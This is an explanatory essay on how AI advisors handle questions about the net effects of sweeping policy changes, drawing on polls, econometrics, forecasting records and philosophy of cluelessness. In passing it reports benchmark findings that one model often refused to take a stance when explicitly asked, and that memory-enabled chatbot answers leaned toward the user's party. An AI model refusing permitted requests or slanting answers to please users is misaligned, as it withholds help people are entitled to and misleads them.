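# How AI advisors should answer questions about the net effects of sweeping societal changes

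## What are net-effect questions, and what are the two ways of answering them badly?

A net-effect question is about whether a large change to a society would, on balance, raise or lower some outcome, or do more good than harm. For example, would a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone) leave people better off after they pay the taxes that fund it? Would a ban on social media for under-16s, like the one that took effect in Australia in December 2025, improve teenagers' lives? If machines took over most paid work, would ordinary people end up richer or poorer? Changes like these affect people in many ways at once, some helpful and some harmful, and the person asking wants to know the combined effect.

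Pollsters ask such questions too. In the summer of 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, asked 1,036 US adults about the effect of AI on society over the next decade. Of these, 52% expected more harm than good, 14% expected more good than harm, and about a third chose neither (AP-NORC, 2026).

### How many people ask chatbots about policy

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information vary a lot with the wording of the survey. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from October 2026. About half of US adults use chatbots for something, but 8% were using them for information about that year's elections, mostly about candidates or issues. Verasight used a broader question in *Views on AI in elections*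 (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults. In that poll, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so about 44% do at least occasionally. About 23% had used one to learn about an ongoing issue, and 24% to check a claim. The 23% figure is probably the most relevant, since a net-effect question is about an issue rather than a candidate.

In a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information that bore directly on their vote (*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*). Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 figures, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

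Conversation logs give a better idea of what people ask. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, and only 9.4% voiced an opinion or argued a case. In the largest of the three collections, policy and legislation made up 18.7% of political conversations, compared with 4.8% for elections and voting. Surveys about elections may therefore miss much of the demand for policy answers. These people had all used a public service or shared a link, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole population. Zu's categories also don't separate questions about what a bill contains from questions about whether it would work, and only the latter are net-effect questions.

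### One channel and the whole

A *channel* is one causal path by which a change affects an outcome. A minimum wage has at least two channels. It raises the pay of workers who keep their jobs, and it may lead employers to hire fewer people. A channel's *sign* is the direction of its effect, which can be positive, negative or none. Channels of the same change that push the outcome in opposite directions are *countervailing channels*. In much public argument about policy, someone correctly identifies one channel and then treats its sign as the sign of the overall effect.

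In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people each earn $10 an hour, or $10,000 an hour in total. The minimum wage then rises to $12. If 50 of them lose their jobs, the other 950 earn $11,400 an hour, so the total rises. If 200 lose their jobs, the remaining 800 earn $9,600, so the total falls. The total falls whenever more than about 167 people lose their jobs. Pay rises and employment falls in both cases, so knowing the direction of each change isn't enough to tell whether total earnings will rise or fall.

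Computer scientists hit the same obstacle when they tried to automate reasoning from signs alone. They used qualitative probabilistic networks, diagrams in which each arrow between variables is marked with a plus or a minus instead of a number. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013), which credits the idea to Wellman in 1990, reports that trade-offs in such a network typically produce ambiguous results. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) gives the example of a flu shot, which makes flu less likely but pain more likely. The signs alone cannot determine whether to have the shot, and the ambiguity spreads to any larger network that contains the same pattern.

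Rough sizes can settle some of these conflicts without exact numbers. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013) does this by marking each influence as strong or weak, but some conflicts remain, and according to the paper, probably no purely qualitative scheme could settle them all. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* adds numbers step by step and stops once the answer is decisive, although in the worst case this takes as much work as the full calculation. An advisor who wants to know whether a net effect is positive or negative can likewise estimate sizes only until one side clearly outweighs the other.

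### What the question leaves open

The town's total was easy to calculate because the example specified several things that people rarely mention when they ask about a real policy. One is the *baseline*, meaning what would happen without the change. Suppose the new minimum wage eliminates 100 jobs. The remaining 900 workers together earn $10,800 an hour, more than the old total of $10,000. But if a shortage of workers would have raised wages to $11 anyway, with nobody laid off, the right comparison is $11,000, and the law has lowered total earnings.

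The effects of a change also depend on its scale. A trial that pays a basic income to 1,000 people leaves national taxes and rents unchanged, while paying everyone might change both. Economists call this a *general-equilibrium effect*, which appears only when a change is large enough to shift prices, wages, taxes or behaviour across a whole society. Similarly, workers who lose their jobs when one firm automates can look for work at other firms, but this option helps them much less if all the other firms are automating too.

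A user who types "will AI be good for society?" also gives no time horizon, so an answer has to assume one. AP-NORC asked about a decade. A Pew survey published in June 2026 asked about the next 20 years, and 40% of US adults expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). The share of pessimists is 12 points lower than in the AP-NORC poll, but the time horizon may not explain the gap because the two surveys also worded the question differently.

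The *value weights* come last. They set how much each kind of outcome, or each group's welfare, counts in the total. In the earlier case of 50 lost jobs, 950 people gain $2 an hour each ($1,900 together) and 50 people lose $10 each ($500). Someone who thinks a dollar lost by a newly unemployed person matters more than 3.8 times as much as a dollar gained by a person in work will call the policy harmful, even while agreeing with its supporters about every fact. The weight is then a *deciding assumption*, one that would reverse the overall verdict if it changed. The *overall verdict* is the model's summary judgement on the net effect, with its stated confidence. The number of lost jobs and the baseline wage can also be deciding assumptions.

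Value weights also distinguish recommendations from predictions. "Total earnings would rise by 14%" is a prediction, and events could prove it wrong. Recommending that the town go ahead requires both that prediction and a view about how much each person's gains and losses should count. Whether a change would do "more good than harm" sounds like a question about predictions, but nobody can answer it without value weights.

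An advisor can let the user supply the criteria. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could look into candidates "according to criteria you choose". Princeton researchers saw similar restraint when they put election questions through 160 people's ChatGPT accounts just before the 2026 midterms. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Other chatbots may be less careful. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some recommend candidates. Developers have written rules on this.

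Many policy questions, however, don't ask for a recommendation the way a question about how to vote does. The Princeton team also asked, "How have the tariffs affected the country?" That question doesn't specify a baseline or an outcome, but an advisor could choose them and give an estimate. Reticence makes much less sense here than it does when someone asks how to vote.

### Two bad answers to one question

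*False confidence* is stating a verdict more firmly than the evidence allows. *Empty agnosticism* is declining to judge, or listing both sides, when the evidence allows a more informative answer. Suppose a parent asks whether banning social media for under-16s would do more good than harm. A falsely confident model might reply:

> Yes, a ban would clearly improve teenagers' mental health, because social media is the main cause of its decline. The benefits would far outweigh any minor inconvenience.

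An emptily agnostic one might reply:

> A ban could protect some young people from harmful content, but it could also cut others off from friends and support. Whether it would do more good than harm is a complex question that depends on many factors.

The confident reply treats one channel as the whole effect and dismisses the others as an inconvenience. It also leaves out how many teenagers would leave the platforms. If most kept their accounts, both the good and bad effects of losing access would be smaller, and the word "clearly" would be much too strong.

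The agnostic reply is true, but the parent already knew everything in it. With a few nouns changed, its two sentences could answer a question about banning energy drinks. The reply leaves out which factors matter most, which channel is likely to be larger, and what finding would decide the answer. It could have included the point about compliance, for instance, which requires no research. Sometimes the evidence is too thin for a verdict, and the model is then right to admit ignorance, but the admission is empty if the model could have offered more.

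Listing both sides does not guarantee neutrality either. In the Princeton audit, answers with ChatGPT's memory switched on leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. CITP Blog attributes the lean to what the answers emphasised and reports no substantial difference in tone or sources. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but an answer can evidently lean without giving a verdict, and readers will find a lean in emphasis harder to argue with than an open claim.

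Tests of real models provide some evidence of both failings. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of contested issues, repeatedly gave nine models neutral prompts. When asked whether the US penny should stay in circulation, seven models overwhelmingly answered that it should go, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, chose to keep it in every trial. The prompts did ask for a stance, and a model can give the same answer every time without claiming certainty. Still, a user who asks once gets one side, with no hint that another model reliably takes the other. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a stance even when the prompt explicitly asked for one. The tests date from 2025, so they show that both failings occur but not how common they are now.

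### Why calibration is not enough

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true. If a model gives each of a hundred claims an 80% probability and about 80 of them prove true, it is calibrated. Calibration is a good cure for false confidence, but it does nothing about empty agnosticism.

To see why, take 100 claims of the form "this policy would raise employment", of which 50 are true. A model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, and a coin would have told the user as much. What the model lacks is *informativeness*: how far an answer separates likely from unlikely outcomes, beyond what a base rate already says. (The base rate here is the share of all such claims that are true.)

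The *Brier score* measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The model that always answers 50% is off by 0.5 every time, so it scores 0.5² = 0.25. Another model might give 80% to 50 claims, of which 40 prove true, and 20% to another 50, of which 10 prove true. This model is also calibrated, but it is off by 0.2 on 80 claims and by 0.8 on 20, so it scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

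| Confidence in the answer it favours | How often that answer is right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.36 |

The lower two rows show false confidence. The model that claims certainty and is right 80% of the time still does better than the one that never commits, because its answers are informative. The answers of the model in the last row are only slightly informative, and its overconfidence outweighs that benefit.

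If a model states confidence *p* in the answers it favours and is right a fraction *q* of the time, its score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero for a model that always says 50%. The first term is largest at *q* = 50% and falls as the model gets better at telling true claims from false ones. The score therefore penalises empty agnosticism only through the first term, which a test of calibration alone leaves out.

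A score means little until someone compares it with the base rate. If 80 of the 100 claims had been true, a model could have scored 0.16 by answering 80% every time, without distinguishing between true and false claims. Where the evidence supports nothing better than 50%, 0.25 is the best available score, so a critic who accuses a model of empty agnosticism must show that a better answer was possible from the same evidence.

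A model may also give an *imprecise credence*, a range of probabilities such as "between 55% and 75%". This can be more honest than a point estimate and still favor one answer. But a range from 0% to 100% is equivalent to the agnostic reply. The reply to the parent contained no figures, so it could not have been penalized for poor calibration or a poor Brier score.

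## How much can anyone know about the net effect of a sweeping change?

An AI model learns about policy from what people have measured and written, so its answer to a net-effect question can hardly be more certain than that evidence. The evidence is often weaker than the published figures make it look. In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), the econometrician Charles Manski argued that analysts regularly state the consequences of a policy as if they were certain, when their predictions rest on critical, unsupported assumptions. Much of his later work is about what analysts could honestly say instead.

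### Why predictions look surer than they are

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) lists six practices that produce incredible certitude. People accept some conventional predictions without knowing whether they are true. In "dueling certitudes", analysts start from different assumptions and publish contradictory predictions. Some analysts choose assumptions that lead to a conclusion they already favour. Others rely on an untenable assumption to apply a finding to a new place or time, which Manski calls "wishful extrapolation". The last two practices are errors of logic and premature press coverage.

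Manski blames incentives, because scientists gain from strong, novel findings and an impatient public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. In a speech accepting a Frontiers Award in June, Manski (2026) said that the resulting policies maximise hypothetical welfare instead of actual welfare. Governments that think they know the answer also see little value in further research or strategies for coping with uncertainty.

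Dueling certitudes, in which experts confidently make contradictory predictions, are especially easy for an AI advisor to handle badly. It might repeat one side's figure with unwarranted confidence or say only that economists disagree. The user would learn more from hearing which assumption the two sides disagree on.

### A range instead of a number

Manski's alternative is *partial identification*. The analyst first works out what the data show under weak assumptions that nearly everyone would accept. This usually narrows the range of possible effects without reducing it to a single number. The analyst then adds stronger assumptions and reports how much further each one narrows the range.

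Suppose a government wants to know whether free childcare would raise employment among parents. It runs a large trial, but only 60% of parents are willing to take part. Among them, free childcare raises the share in work by 5 percentage points. The other 40% never receive it, and 80% of them currently have jobs. If *e* is the unknown effect on this second group, the effect on all parents is the weighted average:

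0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × *e* = 3 + 0.4*e*

If we assume nothing about *e*, it could be anywhere from −80 (every working parent in the group quits) to +20 (everyone in the group without a job finds one). The range for all parents is then 40 points wide.

| Assumption about the parents outside the trial | Effect on employment among all parents |
|---|---|
| None | −29 to +11 points |
| Employment changes by at most 10 points either way | −1 to +7 points |
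| Employment changes by at most 5 points either way | +1 to +5 points |
| They respond exactly like the parents in the trial | +5 points |

Every row uses the same data. Only the last assumption gives a single number, and it is also the hardest to believe, since parents who refuse to join a childcare trial probably differ from those who volunteer. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less believable the more an analyst assumes.

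However, the government doesn't need the last row to tell whether the overall effect is positive or negative. The effect is positive whenever *e* is above −7.5, so an advisor could say that free childcare would raise employment unless it cut employment by more than 7.5 points among the parents who stayed out of the trial. The user can then judge whether such a large fall is plausible.

Enrolling more volunteers would reduce *statistical imprecision*, the error from observing a limited number of people, but it would not narrow the range, because the government would still know nothing about the parents who refused. Manski calls the remaining gap an *identification problem* and argues that such problems are often the main difficulty in policy research. A reported margin of error usually covers only statistical imprecision.

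Critics object that honest ranges can be too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran, who in 1954 had helped to propose a worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, later judged that it gave values too large to be useful. That is true of the first row of the table. The second row is more useful, even though its range includes zero. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends choosing the policy with the smallest *maximum regret*, meaning the largest amount by which it could fall short of the best available choice. If employment is all that matters, introducing the scheme could lower employment by at most 1 point, while rejecting it could forgo a gain of up to 7. If the government can offer the scheme to some parents and not others, offering it to seven-eighths of them minimises the maximum regret, at 7/8 of a point. The rule ignores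 probabilities, however, so someone with good reason to think the bad end of the range much more likely might choose differently.

### One dataset, many answers

Researchers also disagree about what a given set of data shows. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All the teams received the same survey data from 31 countries, along with figures on immigration. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to publish.

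The teams produced 1,253 usable statistical models. A little more than half gave an effect that the usual test could not distinguish from zero, about a quarter gave a negative effect, and 16.9% gave a positive one. The teams drew 89 conclusions in total, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged in the other 12 that the data could not test it.

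Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, such as which countries a team included and how much experience it had. The research design accounted for 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and the researchers' characteristics for at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Teams with more expertise did not agree more closely than other teams.

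Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since the survey asked about six different policies and the organisers supplied two measures of immigration. Most of the estimates also lay close to zero, and much of the variation was between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce the common situation in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. An advisor who had read only one team's report could easily have come away with the wrong impression, but the 1,253 estimates together support the fairly informative conclusion that any effect visible in these data is small.

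The evidence from this experiment that political bias affects research findings is fragile. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that teams with pro-immigration views found more favourable effects. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) then identified a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the claim. With the error corrected, the association was no longer statistically significant. Ideology may still play a role, but an advisor shouldn't use this study to dismiss research because of the researchers' politics.

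Immigration and welfare may be unusually messy. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine the data behind it. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and only 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes held up much less well, with about a third of the new estimates falling within a narrow margin of the original. Experiments were more robust than observational studies, and the evidence on national policies is mostly observational.

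The direction of a published effect is therefore more reliable than its size. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* supports this with 16 collections of results from different fields, in which most statistically significant findings seem to have the correct sign. Estimates of size can still differ enough to change a verdict. Huntington-Klein, Portner and Gallegos (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, gave 146 teams of economists the same policy question and data, and the middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers prescribed a research design and supplied cleaned data, the span was still 2.4 points. In the childcare example, an error of that size in the trial result would shift the overall effect by about 1.4 points.

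Published margins of error don't make up for this. In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) used estimates from earlier studies to predict those in later validation studies across many topics. The later estimates did not fall within the predicted ranges at the rates implied by the earlier studies' stated uncertainty. The economics literature is therefore poorly calibrated, and a model that copies its margins of error will be too.

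### From a pilot to a whole country

A well-run pilot avoids many of these problems, because researchers randomly choose who receives the programme and compare them with people who don't. It still shows only what happened to those participants, in that place and under those conditions.

The same type of programme can have very different effects in different places. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme, such as cash payments that require children to attend school. Collins's *Generalisability* reports Vivalt's finding that one study correctly predicted the sign of a similar study's effect 61% of the time. An advisor who stated 61% confidence each time would be calibrated, but the Brier score would be about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Predictions of size were off by about 249%. Predictions based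 on the average of earlier results were closer, with a typical gap of almost 100% according to 80,000 Hours, a podcast that interviewed Vivalt.

If several studies exist, an analyst can use the variation in their results to estimate the probability of a positive effect in a new setting. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) recommends estimating how much the true effects differ between settings, after removing the differences due to chance. Suppose a type of programme raises school enrolment by 2 percentage points on average, and its true effects follow a bell curve across settings. The effect will be positive in about 84% of settings if the standard deviation is 2 points, but in about 69% if it is 4 points. Vivalt also shows that taking the characteristics of each study into account appreciably reduces the unexplained variation, so an advisor who knows something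 about the new setting can make a better estimate than these overall percentages.

Vivalt found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. A similar gap appears in research on nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two US government units. Collins quotes an analysis that attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, with journals printing striking results and leaving out dull ones. An advisor who relies on published pilots should therefore expect a national programme to have a smaller effect than the pilots did, even before considering its scale.

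A large-scale change can have general-equilibrium effects that a small pilot cannot detect. The childcare calculation assumed that the volunteers would respond to a national scheme as they had to the trial. But a national scheme might raise nursery fees or create a shortage of staff, in which case even the 5-point effect would no longer hold. The US income-maintenance experiments of the 1970s were early trials of a guaranteed income. Manski notes that many economists who studied them came to doubt that random assignment alone could show what a full programme would do.

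Researchers can measure some of these effects by running experiments on whole local economies. *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* describes a programme in rural Kenya that paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in 653 villages. The payments totalled over 15% of local GDP. People who received nothing also gained, and prices hardly rose. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* reports an experiment across 157 sub-districts in India, each with 60,000 people, in which running a public employment scheme better raised the earnings of low-income households by 12.7%. Effects on the wider economy can add to a programme's benefits, so an advisor shouldn't assume that a larger scale always makes the results worse.

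Neither experiment shows what a basic income would do in a rich country, largely because of financing. The money in Kenya came from outside the villages, while a national basic income has to be funded from inside the country. If 200 million adults each received $500 a month, the annual cost would be $1.2 trillion. If taxes covered all of it, the average adult would pay an extra $6,000 a year and receive $6,000. The policy would redistribute income, but the average gain would be zero before anyone changed their behaviour. A pilot that gives participants $6,000 of a donor's money tests a different policy, because they aren't taxed to fund it.

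### How well experts have predicted

Experts might still be able to combine such fragments into a good overall judgement. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock described the best-known test of this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For many questions, they gave probabilities that something, such as economic growth or political freedom, would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average, they did worse than if they had given each answer a probability of one-third. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they called certain did not.

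Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Among the experts, those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily beat those who explained everything with one big theory. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging because some forecasters did well year after year, but most of the questions had deadlines within about a year. The questions were also about events, and anyone can score a forecast of an event once the date passes, whether it came from a person or an AI model. Scoring a forecast of a policy's *effect* also requires knowing what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe.

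Randomised experiments do supply a baseline, and experts predict their results better. In *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a tedious typing task. The average of their forecasts was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate. An advisor that finds several expert forecasts should usually prefer their average to the most eminent expert's forecast. But the task lasted only a few minutes and each incentive affected effort in essentially one way, so the results were far easier to predict than those of a national reform.

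### Germany's minimum wage and Brexit

Economists can compare published forecasts with later estimates of the effect for two large changes. Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour on 1 January 2015. Andreas Knabe, Ronnie Schöb and Marcel Thum calculated in 2014 that it could eliminate up to about 900,000 jobs if the labour market was competitive, and roughly half as many if employers had some power to hold wages down.

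Later studies found much smaller losses or none. Mario Bossler and Hans-Dieter Gerner (2020) compared affected workplaces with unaffected ones and estimated a loss of 45,000 to 68,000 jobs. Christian Dustmann and colleagues, in *Reallocation Effects of the Minimum Wage* (2022), found that wages rose and employment did not fall. Up to 17% of the wage gain came from low-paid workers moving to larger firms that paid better. The forecasters were right that low wages would rise, but their highest figure for job losses was at least 13 times too large and their lower one more than six times. The assumption about employers' power mattered a great deal, but it explains only part of the error.

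In May 2016, a month before the UK voted to leave the European Union, its finance ministry predicted that a vote to leave would cause a recession. It expected GDP to be 3.6% lower after two years than if the country had voted to remain, and unemployment to be about 500,000 higher. Instead, the economy kept growing, and the unemployment rate fell from about 5% to about 4% over the next two years. The forecast did not account for any response by the Bank of England, which cut interest rates in August 2016.

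The UK economy's growth after the Brexit vote doesn't show that the vote had no cost, since the economy might have grown faster without it. *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (2019), by Benjamin Born and colleagues, compares UK output with a baseline made from a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had closely tracked the UK's before 2016. By the end of 2018, UK output was 1.7% to 2.5% below that baseline. Many people concluded that economists had simply been wrong about Brexit because the recession they forecast didn't happen. Economists were right to forecast a loss, though they overestimated its size.

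The long-run forecasts have done better. The ministry predicted that GDP would be 6.2% lower after 15 years if the UK left with a negotiated trade deal. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), estimated that the loss had already reached 6% to 8% by 2025. They found that economists' forecasts were accurate over five years but underestimated the damage over ten. These estimates depend on which countries the UK is compared with, and the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis make that choice harder. The UK's official budget forecaster has assumed a smaller long-run loss, about 4% of productivity.

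In both cases economists correctly predicted the direction of some effects but misjudged size, timing or both. An advisor therefore has reason to make a prediction like "low wages will rise" or "trade barriers will reduce output" with some confidence, but to give the size of the effect on jobs or GDP as a wide range.

### Which parts of a net-effect question have answers

Some parts of the question need little more than arithmetic. An advisor can calculate what a basic income would cost and which households would pay more in tax than they received, and can state the results firmly. If trials exist, it can usually estimate the effects on people who directly receive a benefit too. It should widen the range of that estimate to allow for the new setting, and expect a smaller effect than the trials found.

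Effects on wages, prices and employment across a society are harder to know, and precedent matters most for these. Researchers studying Germany's €8.50 minimum wage could compare regions where many workers had earned less than that with regions where few had. This let them measure the overall effect on employment without measuring every channel and adding up the results. A question about a similar minimum wage in a similar country therefore has an informative answer, even though the channels push in different directions and nobody can put a number on each one.

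The net effect of mass automation is hard to measure because firms in most countries are adopting AI at the same time, so no unaffected country can serve as a baseline. Researchers can compare firms or regions that adopt it sooner with those that adopt it later, but these comparisons miss any effect that reaches all of them. To estimate those shared effects, researchers have to take the baseline from a theoretical model, and economists disagree about which one to use. Long-term effects are even harder to estimate. Nobody has good data on how a reform will change politics or social norms a generation later, and some philosophers argue that its consequences over centuries can't be estimated at all.

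Data can't determine how much weight each effect deserves, but an advisor can show how much the answer depends on those weights. Germany's minimum wage covered about four million jobs that had paid less than €8.50. Assume that all of those workers got a rise and that the estimate of 45,000 to 68,000 lost jobs is right. Then anyone who thinks the law did more harm than good, counting only wages and jobs, must believe that one lost job outweighs pay rises for roughly 60 to 90 other workers.

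## When is "nobody can tell" the right answer?

Some philosophers would answer almost every net-effect question with "nobody can tell". Their best-known argument is in James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks the theory that consequences alone make an act right or wrong. Lenman argues that we have no idea whether an act does more good than harm. To know, we would have to count all its consequences, including those centuries away. The distant ones probably add up to far more than the near ones, and we know nothing about them.

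*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates this with a priest's story that a boy called Johann Kühberger saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. A sweeping policy changes millions of lives at once, so it should have far more of these hidden consequences than one rescue. If Lenman is right, an advisor who declines to judge such a policy is only being honest.

### Why most unknown effects don't matter

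It is wrong to reply that effects fade with time, like the ripples on a pond to which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them. Greaves explains why in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a consequence of your stopping.

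The effects don't cancel out either. Suppose 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit of value, with equal chances. The total will typically be about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it will typically be about 800 units from zero. Greaves therefore accepts that we can't know which of two acts will actually turn out better.

However, we can still compare their *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that helping the old lady does one unit of good, and that the distant effects are equally likely to add or subtract 800 units. The expected value is 0.5 × 801 + 0.5 × (−799) = 1, the same as if the distant effects didn't exist. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

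This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory answers. If all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give red a probability of one-half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one-tenth when the options are ten listed colours. Greaves answers that the principle needs limits but clearly works in some cases, such as a coin you know nothing about. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argues that practical reasoning can't do without it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and other cases fails.

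If Greaves is right, simple cluelessness gives an advisor no reason to withhold a verdict. Introducing a basic income could have unforeseen consequences, but so could keeping the present system.

### When the unknowns don't balance

*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. Greaves uses the term for cases where we have some reasons to expect one option's indirect effects to be systematically better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

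Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect people from malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives that the nets save, but saving children also affects the size of the population. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, and the studies that Mogensen reviews disagree about whether the fall in births offsets the lives saved. A larger population could damage the environment or speed up innovation. Foreign-funded health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments involve different mechanisms, so they aren't mirror images like the two stories about the dictator, and we can't assume that they cancel.

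Greaves notes that governments face the same problem with any large-scale decision, such as whether to raise taxes to spend more on education. A basic income, for example, might give people the security to oppose their government, or it might make them dependent on whoever sets the amount. Both arguments are reasonable, and we would learn little about either from a two-year trial.

Most people who are unsure about a basic income would stay unsure after hearing a slight new argument for or against it. An answer of 50% would misdescribe their uncertainty, because it would mean the arguments balanced exactly, and then even a slight new argument should tip the verdict.

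Our ability to predict a policy's effects fades over time, so the idea that the effects themselves fade might seem more promising here. Mogensen replies that even a tiny effect can matter if it changes the chance of something permanent. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If so, a policy's most important effect might be one that nobody would think to measure.

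### A range of probabilities

Greaves and Mogensen both consider using imprecise credences, or ranges of probabilities, to represent complex cluelessness. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers. A donor can buy bednets, which bring a child 10 units of benefit, or grant a seriously ill child's wish, which brings 1 unit. Future generations gain 50 units if natural resources last and lose 100 if the resources run out. The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys the nets.

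If *p* is the chance of running out after buying the nets, their expected value is:

10 + 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 60 − 150*p*

The nets are worth 15 units if *p* is 30% and −60 if it is 80%. The wish is worth 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6 units, so the nets are better than the wish only if *p* is below 36%.

Under the *maximality rule*, you should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in your range. Here neither option does, so the rule permits both. Mogensen argues that our real evidence about bednets may be just as inconclusive. If so, someone who wants only to do the most good needn't prefer bednets to granting wishes. Mogensen is still inclined to believe that bednets are better, but doesn't know how to defend that belief without understating the uncertainty.

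As in the childcare example, a range prevents a verdict only if it includes the point where the sign changes. If the chance of running out were between 10% and 35%, the nets would be better across the whole range, and "nobody can tell" would be false.

### Objections to ranges

Many decision theorists think that a rational person should settle on a single probability, because they eventually have to act. The philosopher Adam Elga argues for this using two bets, and the argument works just as well with two policies. Suppose the chance that AI replaces most workers within 20 years is between 20% and 80%. Policy A gains 15 units if it doesn't happen and loses 10 if it does, while policy B does the reverse. The expected value of each policy runs from −5 to +10, so the maximality rule permits a government to reject A and then to reject B. Yet adopting both would gain 5 units whatever happened.

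Mogensen replies that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Whether or not this successfully defends the rule, an advisor has a reason to look at combinations of choices. Someone who asked about A and B separately might hear "nobody can tell" twice and never learn that the two together were a safe bet.

Another objection is that the ends of the range are arbitrary too. Mogensen admits that there is no accepted method for setting its width and that the argument rests largely on intuition. In the bednet example, a range of 30% to 35% clearly favours the nets, while a range of 30% to 37% gives no verdict. An advisor could therefore go from a firm answer to agnosticism by slightly widening a range that had little basis to begin with.

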